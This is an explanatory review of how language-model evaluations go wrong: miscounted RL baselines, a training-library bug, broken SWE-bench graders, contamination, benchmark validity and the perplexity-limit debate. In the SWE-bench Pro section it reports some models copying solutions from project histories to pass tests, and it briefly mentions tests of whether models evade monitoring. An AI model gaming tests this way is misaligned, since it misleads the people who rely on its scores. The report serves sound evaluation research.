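*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examines seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, some of which reported gains from training with a single example or without correct answers. It compares each paper's score for the untrained model with the developer's official score or with one from Hochlehnert and colleagues, whose study Prabhu co-wrote. Most of the papers reported baselines much lower than these reference scores. In several cases, even the trained model scored below the reference score for the untrained one.

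One of the seven was by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether its answers were right, and it still improved greatly on MATH500. They gave the untrained model's score as 49.4%. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3%. If the scores after training are right, the higher baseline changes the gains as follows:

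| Reward during training | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| For correct answers | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| For certain wrong answers | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| At random | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| For putting any answer in the requested box | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |

The last column mixes two set-ups, as a reader objected in online discussion of the post. Chandak and colleagues had not run the trained models, and a better harness might have added 15 points to the scores both before and after training, leaving the gains unchanged. The reader also found 49% believable, since Qwen's developers had reported only 55.4% for the model on the MATH benchmark, even with four worked examples in the prompt.

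Chandak and colleagues replied that the 55.4% was for the full benchmark, not the 500 problems of MATH500, and that two other papers also reported about 64% on those 500. The first point explains little, because if the 500 problems were selected at random, chance would rarely move the score by more than about four points, and the gap is nine. The agreement between separate papers is more convincing. Chandak and colleagues accepted that retesting every model in one set-up would be better, but said that, as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. Their main point was that if a different prompt or temperature produces the same gain, the training may not have improved the model's reasoning. The reader ended up thinking that the seven papers gave too little evidence for their conclusions, not that the conclusions were false. That seems right. *Selecting Language Models for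 Social Science* is therefore mistaken to call this work an attempted replication that failed to find improvements, since Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers rather than retesting the models.

Shao and colleagues had already warned that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was very sensitive to prompts. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they reported that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised the untrained model's MATH500 score by 19.4%. If that means percentage points, the score would be about 69%, close to the 70.8% the model reached after training on random rewards. They maintain that their findings hold across prompts.

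The random-reward result is partly explained by how often this model writes out its reasoning as computer code, without running it. Before training, it did so in 65% of its answers. Of those answers, 60.9% were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with spurious rewards, the share of answers that used code rose above 90%. If accuracy within each kind of answer had stayed the same, even a complete switch to code would have raised the score only to 60.9%, which would account for about half of the 21-point gain. The model must therefore also have become more accurate within at least one kind of answer, and better formatting could explain some of that improvement.

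In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues showed that random rewards can amplify what a model already tends to do. This can happen because the training algorithm limits how far each update may change the model's probabilities, and the limit is lopsided. The researchers now say the resulting gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability. Their advice to test training methods on several model families does not depend on whether the untrained model scores 49% or 64%.

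*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), another of the seven papers, reported that training on one example raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH500. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7% for the untrained model, which would cut the gain from 38 points to 22. The paper also claimed that the single example did as well as a set of 1,209. A wrong starting score does not affect that comparison, because both training runs started from the same model. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the gain, with one example or the full set, may come from fixing the format of the answers, though they found that some examples produced gains beyond this. To the extent that both training sets mainly fix the format, their equal results show little about how much data a model needs to learn mathematics.

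### When the surprising results hold

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested several of these surprising findings on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using both mathematics problems and logic puzzles. They expected the unusual training methods to work only where a model could already solve many of the problems given enough attempts, which they measured with pass@k before training. The table gives some of the scores; SynLogic is the set of logic puzzles.

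| Training | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Correct rewards | 71.0 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 21.0 |
| Random rewards | 57.5 | 10.2 | 26.8 | 0.0 |
| One selected example | 65.2 | 0.8 | 30.3 | 0.8 |
| Learning only from wrong attempts | 68.7 | 1.5 | 36.9 | 0.0 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning with correct rewards worked in every setting tested, which is good evidence against dismissing the whole approach. The unusual methods mostly worked only for Qwen on mathematics, where its pass@k was high. Exceptions include Qwen's rise from 1.5% to 10.2% on the puzzles after training with random rewards.

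Contamination might explain Qwen's gains in mathematics, since the model could complete many MATH500 problems word for word from their opening part. But Wu and colleagues found no such sign of contamination for a set of puzzles that require applying newly defined mathematical operations, and random rewards still raised Qwen's score on them from 27.2% to 53.6%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, 2026) gives a theoretical account of how random rewards can help without contamination.

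The baseline problem recurs even here. Wu and colleagues reported a score of 40.8% on MATH500 for untrained Qwen2.5-7B, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6%. The higher baseline is above the 57.5% that the model reached with random rewards, though below the 71.0% it reached with correct ones. So a better prompt may have improved Qwen's mathematics score at least as much as random rewards did. This fits Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the unusual methods mainly bring out abilities a model already has. The contrast with SynLogic is safer, because correct rewards raised Qwen's score there by 41 points and a single example did not raise it at all.

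### A bug on one side of the comparison

The retests so far concern how researchers tested a baseline, but a baseline can also be weak because its developers trained it badly, which better prompts or harnesses will not reveal. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found such a case in research on combining supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The standard pipeline does supervised fine-tuning first and then reinforcement learning. Several groups had proposed mixing the two in a single stage and reported better scores.

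Training software computes a gradient, which gives the change to each parameter that would best reduce the model's error on a batch of examples. When a batch is too large for a graphics processor's memory, the software splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients, and passes the total to the optimizer, the program that changes the parameters. DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, can save more of that memory by keeping the optimizer in the computer's main memory. From September 2024, its code for this option copied gradients to main memory only after the first micro-batch. It added up the later gradients on the graphics processor but never passed them to the optimizer. With eight micro-batches, seven eighths of the examples in each batch would have had no effect. Nothing crashed, and the model still learned, but less than it should have. The fix was to move one instruction so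 that it runs after every micro-batch.

The second bug was in how OpenRLHF, a training program that uses DeepSpeed, averaged the error. Suppose one group of examples has 100 tokens with an average error of 2 and another has 900 tokens with an average error of 1. The average over all 1,000 tokens is 1.1. OpenRLHF averaged the two group averages instead and got 1.5, so each token in the short group counted nine times as much as one in the long group. This shortcut came from pretraining code, where every group has the same number of tokens and both methods give the same result.

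Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each version of the software and averaged the scores over five mathematics tests and one test of general knowledge.

| Software for supervised fine-tuning | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 | 0.2 |
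| verl, a separate program | 53.8 | 0.1 |

The optimizer bug accounts for nearly all the difference. The averaging bug's effect is small enough that three runs leave some doubt about it. The repaired software scores close to verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, and this is strong evidence that 54 is about the right score for this training set-up.

They then ran the full standard pipeline and compared its scores with the published scores of the mixed methods. The next table uses a different average, taken over six mathematics tests, and adds a second average over three tests of science and general knowledge, subjects the training data did not cover.

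| Method | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, corrected | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| Standard pipeline, corrected | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

In mathematics, the corrected pipeline leads the best mixed method, SRFT, by 3.8 points, and the pipeline's three runs had a standard deviation of 0.3. A shortened version with a tenth of the reinforcement learning steps still scored 55.6 and used less compute than LUFFY. Outside mathematics, SRFT still leads by 2.6 points. Most of that lead comes from GPQA-Diamond, where it scored 46.4% against 40.6%, a gap that chance could easily produce with 198 questions. The corrected pipeline, HPT and a fifth method, ReLIFT (reported score 59.5), are also too close outside mathematics to rank.

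With Llama-3.1-8B, the corrected pipeline averaged 43.7 on five mathematics tests, and the best mixed method averaged 21.5. That gap is less reliable than it looks because the figures for three of the methods come from papers that used a different chat template. Limozin and colleagues reran LUFFY and ReLIFT once each, and the methods scored 14.4 and 15.6 respectively.

The weak baseline spread through shared software and copied scores. LUFFY trained its baseline with OpenRLHF and DeepSpeed. ReLIFT used Llama-Factory, which can rely on the same DeepSpeed code, though its exact settings have not been released. Prefix-RFT took its baseline scores from LUFFY. All three papers built their new methods in verl, so the optimizer bug lowered only the baseline scores. Readers could have mistaken the papers for independent confirmations of one another when they shared the same error. Rerunning LUFFY's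 baseline with the original code would have reproduced the wrong score, so exposing the error required a second, separately written program.

SRFT's baseline was weak for another reason: its developers set the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the parameters, ten times lower than the other groups did. On the six tests used to measure the bugs, they reported 55.9 for their method and 49.7 for supervised fine-tuning. Limozin and colleagues' better-tuned baseline scored 53.8, which cuts the lead from 6.2 points to 2.1. HPT's developers did not describe their baseline's training in enough detail to show what, if anything, went wrong.

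The published comparisons therefore no longer support the claim that mixing the two kinds of training beats doing them in sequence, at least for these two models on mathematics. SRFT still scores higher than corrected supervised fine-tuning alone, and a mixed stage might improve a model that has already had proper supervised fine-tuning. None of the groups reported testing this, because they presented their methods as replacements for the two-stage pipeline.

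## Audits of whether benchmarks measure what they name

The retests of small mathematics models corrected the harness, the baseline or the training software but kept the same test items, and even a careful rerun repeats any faults in those items. If a coding model scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified in every laboratory that tries it, the claim that it can fix 80% of such bugs may still be false. The grader may reject correct fixes, in which case the model is better than its score, or the model may have seen the fixes in training, in which case it is probably worse. Even if the 80% is right, success at small repairs to Python projects is weak evidence of how well the model would do the rest of a programmer's job.

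### Graders that reject correct answers

The simplest fault is a wrong answer key. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors and concludes that no model can score much above 93% without cheating. The ceiling may be slightly higher, because a model that guesses on a question with no right answer will match the key about a quarter of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, so these errors may account for more than half of the 9.8 points it missed.

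Coding benchmarks can go wrong in more ways. Researchers built the original SWE-bench in 2023 from the records of 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a real problem report and the code as it stood before the project's programmers fixed the problem, and it writes its own fix. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the model cannot see. One set fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed. The other passes on both the old and the fixed code, and checks that the model's fix has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

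Most of the difficulty arises because the projects' programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, so the tests may reject a different fix that works equally well. In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove tasks with such tests. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

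| Flaw | Tasks | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require details that the task does not mention | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Tests check features that the task does not ask for | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other problems | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

The 59.4% is the share of flawed tasks among the 138 that the engineers examined. The 82 flawed tasks they found are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. That is a minimum, since they did not examine the other 362, but the rate among those is probably much lower. OpenAI chose the 138 because a strong model kept failing them, and a model is likely to fail tasks with unfair tests. This selection also means the audit could easily have missed tests that accept wrong code, because a model would tend to pass those tasks.

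One flawed task is to make pyreverse, a documentation tool, read Python's type annotations. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem report never mentions, so a working solution that gives its function another name fails. Another task comes from a change that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

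Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10%, or 25 to 50 tasks. OpenAI had many failed attempts to examine, which made unfair tests easier to spot. The two organizations may also have used different criteria for errors. OpenAI counted tasks that its reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible, and a task that requires guessing a function's name can be extremely difficult but still occasionally solvable.

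Such flaws lower scores. Suppose a model can fix 80% of the bugs, but the tests reject everything it writes for the 82 flawed tasks. It would solve about 334 of the remaining 418 tasks and score 67%, 13 points below its actual ability.

Vals AI listed leading models at 93 to 97% in September 2026, above the 83.6% that would be the highest possible score if no honest solution could pass the flawed tasks. A model that scores 97% fails 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. Either many of those tasks are fairer than the reviewers thought, or the models were very good at guessing what the tests required, or they had already learned it.

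### The replacement had the same problem

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. In May 2026, Datacurve released an audit of SWE-bench Pro. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve found that the benchmark's graders gave the wrong verdict on about a third of the attempts it reviewed. Datacurve had a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, to promote. The share of faulty tasks may also differ from a third, since one faulty task can cause wrong verdicts on many attempts.

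OpenAI's own audit supported the criticism. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which OpenAI published on July 8, 2026, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), covers all 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. AI agents that could run the code investigated each task several times before a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers examined each suspect task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

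This time the audit also found tests that were too lenient. They barely check the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. "Too lenient" was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. A benchmark with both faults understates ability on some tasks and overstates it on others, and readers cannot tell from the total score which effect is larger.

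The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 of the 731 tasks. The engineers counted only 482 tasks as sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, and copied answers may explain more. Cursor found copied answers in many of Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

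If a test rejects every model's solution, the task drops out of a paired comparison and cannot change the ranking. It only makes the gap look smaller, so a ten-point lead on the sound tasks appears as seven points when 30% of tasks are unsolvable. Hyrax therefore goes too far in describing the audit as invalidating decisions about which coding tool to buy. The ranking becomes unreliable when a flaw affects models differently, for example because one is better at guessing the names the programmers chose or more inclined to look up the answer.

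### Answers that leaked into training

Contamination usually raises scores, and SWE-bench Verified is very exposed to it. The bug reports, fixes and release notes are public, and many developers train their models on such material. Removing copies of the benchmark from the training data would not be enough, because the projects themselves also contain the corrected code.

OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One task, involving the website-building framework Django, had tests that required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the instructions did not specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2. The model passed because it knew about a later version of the code. This does not show that it had memorised the benchmark, since an experienced Django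 programmer might also have remembered the parameter.

OpenAI looked for contamination more systematically by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 could see the official fix and had 15 turns to try different prompts. Another model judged how much task-specific information each answer contained, and OpenAI also checked for cases where GPT-5 had given the answer away.

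All three models recalled some of the material. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly after seeing a short piece of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the fix from only a task's identification number. This is strong evidence that these models had trained on at least some of the answers. OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall or how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI may be right that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real software development, but it needs those figures to support the claim.

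The size of the effect matters because contamination can hide the scoring errors that bad graders cause. The model that scores 67% does so because its fixes fail on the 82 flawed tasks. If it had memorized during training what the tests require on 65 of them, it would solve 399 tasks and score 80%, which happens to equal its true ability. An equally capable model that never saw the fixes would still score 67%. The first model's 13-point lead would be statistically significant and would recur in every rerun.

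Asking a model to recite test items, as OpenAI did, can miss contamination. The model may have learned something useful from an item it cannot repeat, it may refuse to answer, or the evaluator may not find the right prompt. OpenAI left reasoning models out of this test, so the results do not show how much those models would recall. Reciting an item also does not show that the model needed its memory to solve it, so Qwen2.5-7B's recall of MATH500 problems did not prove that contamination caused its gains in mathematics.

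Another approach is to write new items of the same kind and see whether the score falls. The new items may be harder, which one can check by also testing an older model whose training ended before the original benchmark came out. If that model's score falls by as much, the new items are probably harder. If only the newer model's score falls, contamination is the more likely explanation. Small effects are also hard to detect. With 500 old and 500 new items, a fall from 80% to 75% is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of significance. If the new items follow the old ones too closely, a model that has learned the pattern will do well on both.

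Evaluators can also use items that did not exist when the model was trained, such as this year's competition problems. A disappointing score may only mean that the newer problems are harder, as with LIMR's results on AIME 2025. A new problem may closely resemble an old one, and developers do not always disclose when their training data ends. An agent with internet access may find answers published after it was trained. The items also stay new only briefly, so later models need another set.

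DeepSWE combines several of these precautions. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote its 113 tasks from scratch and never submitted them to the 91 projects they concern, so the fixes are not in the projects' public code. Agents work without internet access, and the tests check what the program does rather than how it is written. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.5 led with 70%, 16 points ahead of the next model, whereas top models had similar scores on other leaderboards. Even in an unpaired test, 16 points on 113 tasks is about 2.5 standard errors, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. But the wider spread does not by itself show that the benchmark is more accurate, since it could also arise because the tasks are harder or happen to suit one model.

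Faulty items can also help detect contamination. A model that often gives the keyed answer when the key is wrong has probably seen the key, since solving the question correctly should lead to a different answer. OpenAI's suspicion of the 31 nearly impossible tasks rests on the same reasoning, which holds only if the reviewers are right that a solver who hadn't seen the key would fail.

OpenAI advises developers of new benchmarks to password-protect their files and advises model developers to filter training data strictly for canary strings, unique markers that identify benchmark files. It also recommends privately written tasks with trained human graders, as in its own GDPval benchmark, but acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. Secrecy also hurts reproducibility, because outsiders cannot check items or graders they cannot see. Public access let Datacurve audit SWE-bench Pro.

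### Whether the test matches its name

A benchmark with a perfect grader and items no model has seen may still measure the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers connect benchmarks to the abilities they are supposed to measure. The review began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts read them and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

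For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded the ability it was meant to measure, the task, the scoring rule and the claims its authors made. GSM8K, for instance, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is answering school word problems, and its scoring rule is an exact match with the right answer.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. (The paper later gives 47.8% as the share of all benchmarks with a contested definition, but that share would be about 37%.) Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what they said it did. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

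Bean and colleagues use AIME to show how a benchmark's choice of items can make its scores misleading. The competition does not allow calculators, so its problem writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score would therefore not predict how well it handles larger numbers. A strict output format can instead make a score too low, because the model loses points for something the benchmark was not meant to measure.

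These percentages describe what authors wrote, so they do not show that 59% of benchmarks are invalid. A test without a good definition may still predict useful performance, and some concepts, such as harmlessness, have no agreed definition. The review also gives an obscure benchmark the same weight as one that every developer reports. Its categories required judgement, and when two people coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is the level expected from random coding and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would be about 76% agreement. Other reviewers might therefore get a figure considerably different from 47.8%, whereas it is easier to tell whether a paper contains a statistical test.

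Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 for safety concerns such as bias. They compared how each pair of benchmarks ranked the models. Two tests that both measure reasoning should rank models similarly, and each should agree less with a test of something else. Psychologists have used this method since the 1950s to check whether a questionnaire measures a distinct trait.

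Capability benchmarks failed this test because their rankings often agreed as closely with those of benchmarks for other capabilities as with those of benchmarks for the same one. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, which suggests that the label was used to mean different things. In some cases, a shared format, such as multiple choice, explained the agreement between benchmarks better than a shared subject did.

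This does not show that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in language models. The open models in the study range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and the larger ones tend to be better at nearly everything. A sample of equally large models might show more difference between the capabilities. Even so, a higher score on a "reasoning" benchmark is little evidence that a model has improved at reasoning in particular.

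More troubling, models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, agreed more closely with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. A model could therefore rise in the BBQ ranking by getting better at answering questions in general, without becoming less biased. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models. The bias benchmarks agree only weakly with one another, so it is hard to say which of them, if any, is right, but this uncertainty does not support the claim that a high BBQ score shows low bias.

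Two models with the same score on the same benchmark may have different abilities. If each gets 72% of the questions right, both could be right on as few as 44% of them. A buyer who needs help with one kind of question would have to look at the results item by item.

### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued over a measure that uses no answer keys or graders. On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare models by how well they predict text. He wanted the measure to help set shared safety standards. Eight days later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

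Researchers calculate the pretraining loss by giving a pretrained model text it has not seen and recording the probability p that it assigned to each token that came next. The loss is the average of −log p, so better prediction means a lower loss. The perplexity is the exponential of the loss. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

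Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities emerge mainly through better prediction. He expects more transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better.

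On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but described three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The main one is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used. Anthropic's capability score is its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

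| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which had a higher capability score. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan thinks a model's loss indicates the least it is likely to be capable of, but not the most.

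Kaplan also objects that a developer could evade a limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of making models behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

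Comparing different companies' models is also difficult because the models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77, and the second model looks better only because its tokens are shorter. Davidmanheim pointed out that this would make Anthropic's models appear closer to a fixed limit than OpenAI's, and reported that several people at OpenAI had replied that the adjustment was easy. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this bias, but the developers would still have to agree on which text to use.

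Even OpenAI's own figures may not be fully comparable over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that they differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. This could mean that nearly all the progress in between came from later stages of training, which would support Kaplan's main objection. But OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during that period, and Mowshowitz raises the possibility that the figures do not correct for this. OpenAI also acknowledges that it measured the loss on only a small amount of text.

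In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit on perplexity could slow progress. Among open reasoning models whose pretrained versions had the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35 to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that the estimate applies to them, especially if a limit left reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve.

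Faisal summarizes Kaplan as saying that the limit would not work, which makes the two companies sound further apart than they are. Pachocki had asked for perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan's post calls for a complete system to make up for the drawbacks of loss. Kaplan would add a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

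Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning is convincing, partly because it fits Wu and colleagues' controlled experiments with correct rewards. But his evidence that o3 was more capable than GPT-4.5 comes from a capability score based on benchmarks, and bad graders or contamination could distort that score without affecting the loss. Kaplan also wants independent auditors inside the companies, who could check the figures for models that outsiders cannot test.

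## Surveys of how developers select and announce results

Suppose a developer runs 50 benchmarks on a new model and reports eight of them in the announcement. All eight scores may be accurate and come from sound tests, but readers will get the wrong impression if the model did much worse on the other 42. Outsiders rarely see the other results, but they can record which benchmarks developers report and how often competitors report the same ones.

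### What companies put in their announcements

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, released in 2025. They recorded every benchmark mentioned in the press release or company blog post, but left out the more technical research papers and model cards that often accompany a release. Twenty-seven of the announcements mentioned no benchmark, and the other 112 mentioned 231 different benchmarks in total.

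Of those benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared for only one model. The most popular, the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most popular appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. If developers chose independently, two announcements picked at random would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time.

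The 63.2% figure understates the overlap between announcements, because it gives a test that appeared once the same weight as AIME 2025. The sample also includes models that generate images, audio or video, which need their own tests. Still, a customer comparing two announcements will often find few scores in common.

Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks now serve less as standardized measurements than as "flexible narrative devices" for presenting a story of progress. A more innocent explanation is that developers have to replace benchmarks once they are saturated, meaning that the leading models all score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them.

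The popularity rankings partly support this explanation. Closed models, which outsiders cannot download, were generally ahead of open-weight ones, so their developers would be expected to drop a saturated test first.

| Benchmark | Popularity rank, closed models | Popularity rank, open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1 | 4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4 | 7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 6 | 10 |
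| LiveCodeBench | 14 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 16 | 2 |
| MATH | 24 | 11 |
| MMLU | 35 | 6 |

MMLU fits the pattern well because GPT-4.1 was already close to the ceiling set by the benchmark's faulty answer key. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, fits less well because its items change over time, which should delay saturation.

New benchmarks also need time to spread. About 65 of the 231 dated from 2025, though the true number may be slightly lower because the study includes SWE-bench Verified, which is from 2024. Even if only one developer used each of these 65, the other 81 of the 146 single-developer benchmarks would be older. Some of the 81 may be tests that every other developer had abandoned as too easy. The study has data from only one year and does not analyze the scores, so it cannot distinguish those from tests that were never widely used.

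Developers also describe the same test in different ways, which saturation does not explain. LiveCodeBench's creators present it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it did so. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Some of this is harmless, since programming takes reasoning. But a reader who sees a gain in "coding" in one announcement and in "reasoning" in another may not realise that both come from the same test.

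Long before these announcements, researchers disagreed about what tests measure. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 46 people who worked with language processing systems, most of them academics, about eight tasks such as translation and summarisation. Respondents rated, on a scale from 1 to 6, how clearly and consistently the field defined each task. Ratings for sentiment analysis, which means judging whether a text is positive or negative, ranged from 2 to 6. Respondents also tended to think better of the benchmarks for tasks they considered well defined. The link was weak, and translation was an exception, with a fairly clear definition but poorly regarded scoring methods. Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that respondents' opinions of a task may have influenced their opinions of its benchmarks.

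Developers also write some of the tests themselves. Of the 231 benchmarks, 36 came wholly or partly from a developer that used them on its own models, and OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. A company has a good reason to write a harder test when the existing ones are too easy for its models. But it also knows what its models are good at, and may choose tasks that suit them without intending to mislead anyone.

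The study is good evidence that announcements are hard to compare, and the shifting labels suggest that presentation matters as well as measurement. It is weaker evidence that developers choose benchmarks mainly for the story they support. Baack and colleagues also argue that developers use general-knowledge benchmarks to imply progress towards replacing human workers. Their evidence is largely what the benchmarks' creators wrote in their papers, but a developer can report a GPQA score without sharing or even knowing the creators' aims.

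### Missing results and missing settings

A benchmark's absence from an announcement does not show that the model did badly on it. The developer may have considered the test saturated or flawed, never run it, or published the result elsewhere. For example, none of the 231 benchmarks tested for bias or safety, but the study excluded model cards, where developers usually report such tests. Counting benchmarks also cannot show why a developer omitted one, because hiding bad scores and dropping easy tests could produce the same list.

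Someone has to run the test to find out whether an omitted result was bad. Hochlehnert and colleagues did this for OpenThinker2 and found that it did worse than its predecessor on three benchmarks left out of its announcement. One example is not enough to tell how often this happens.

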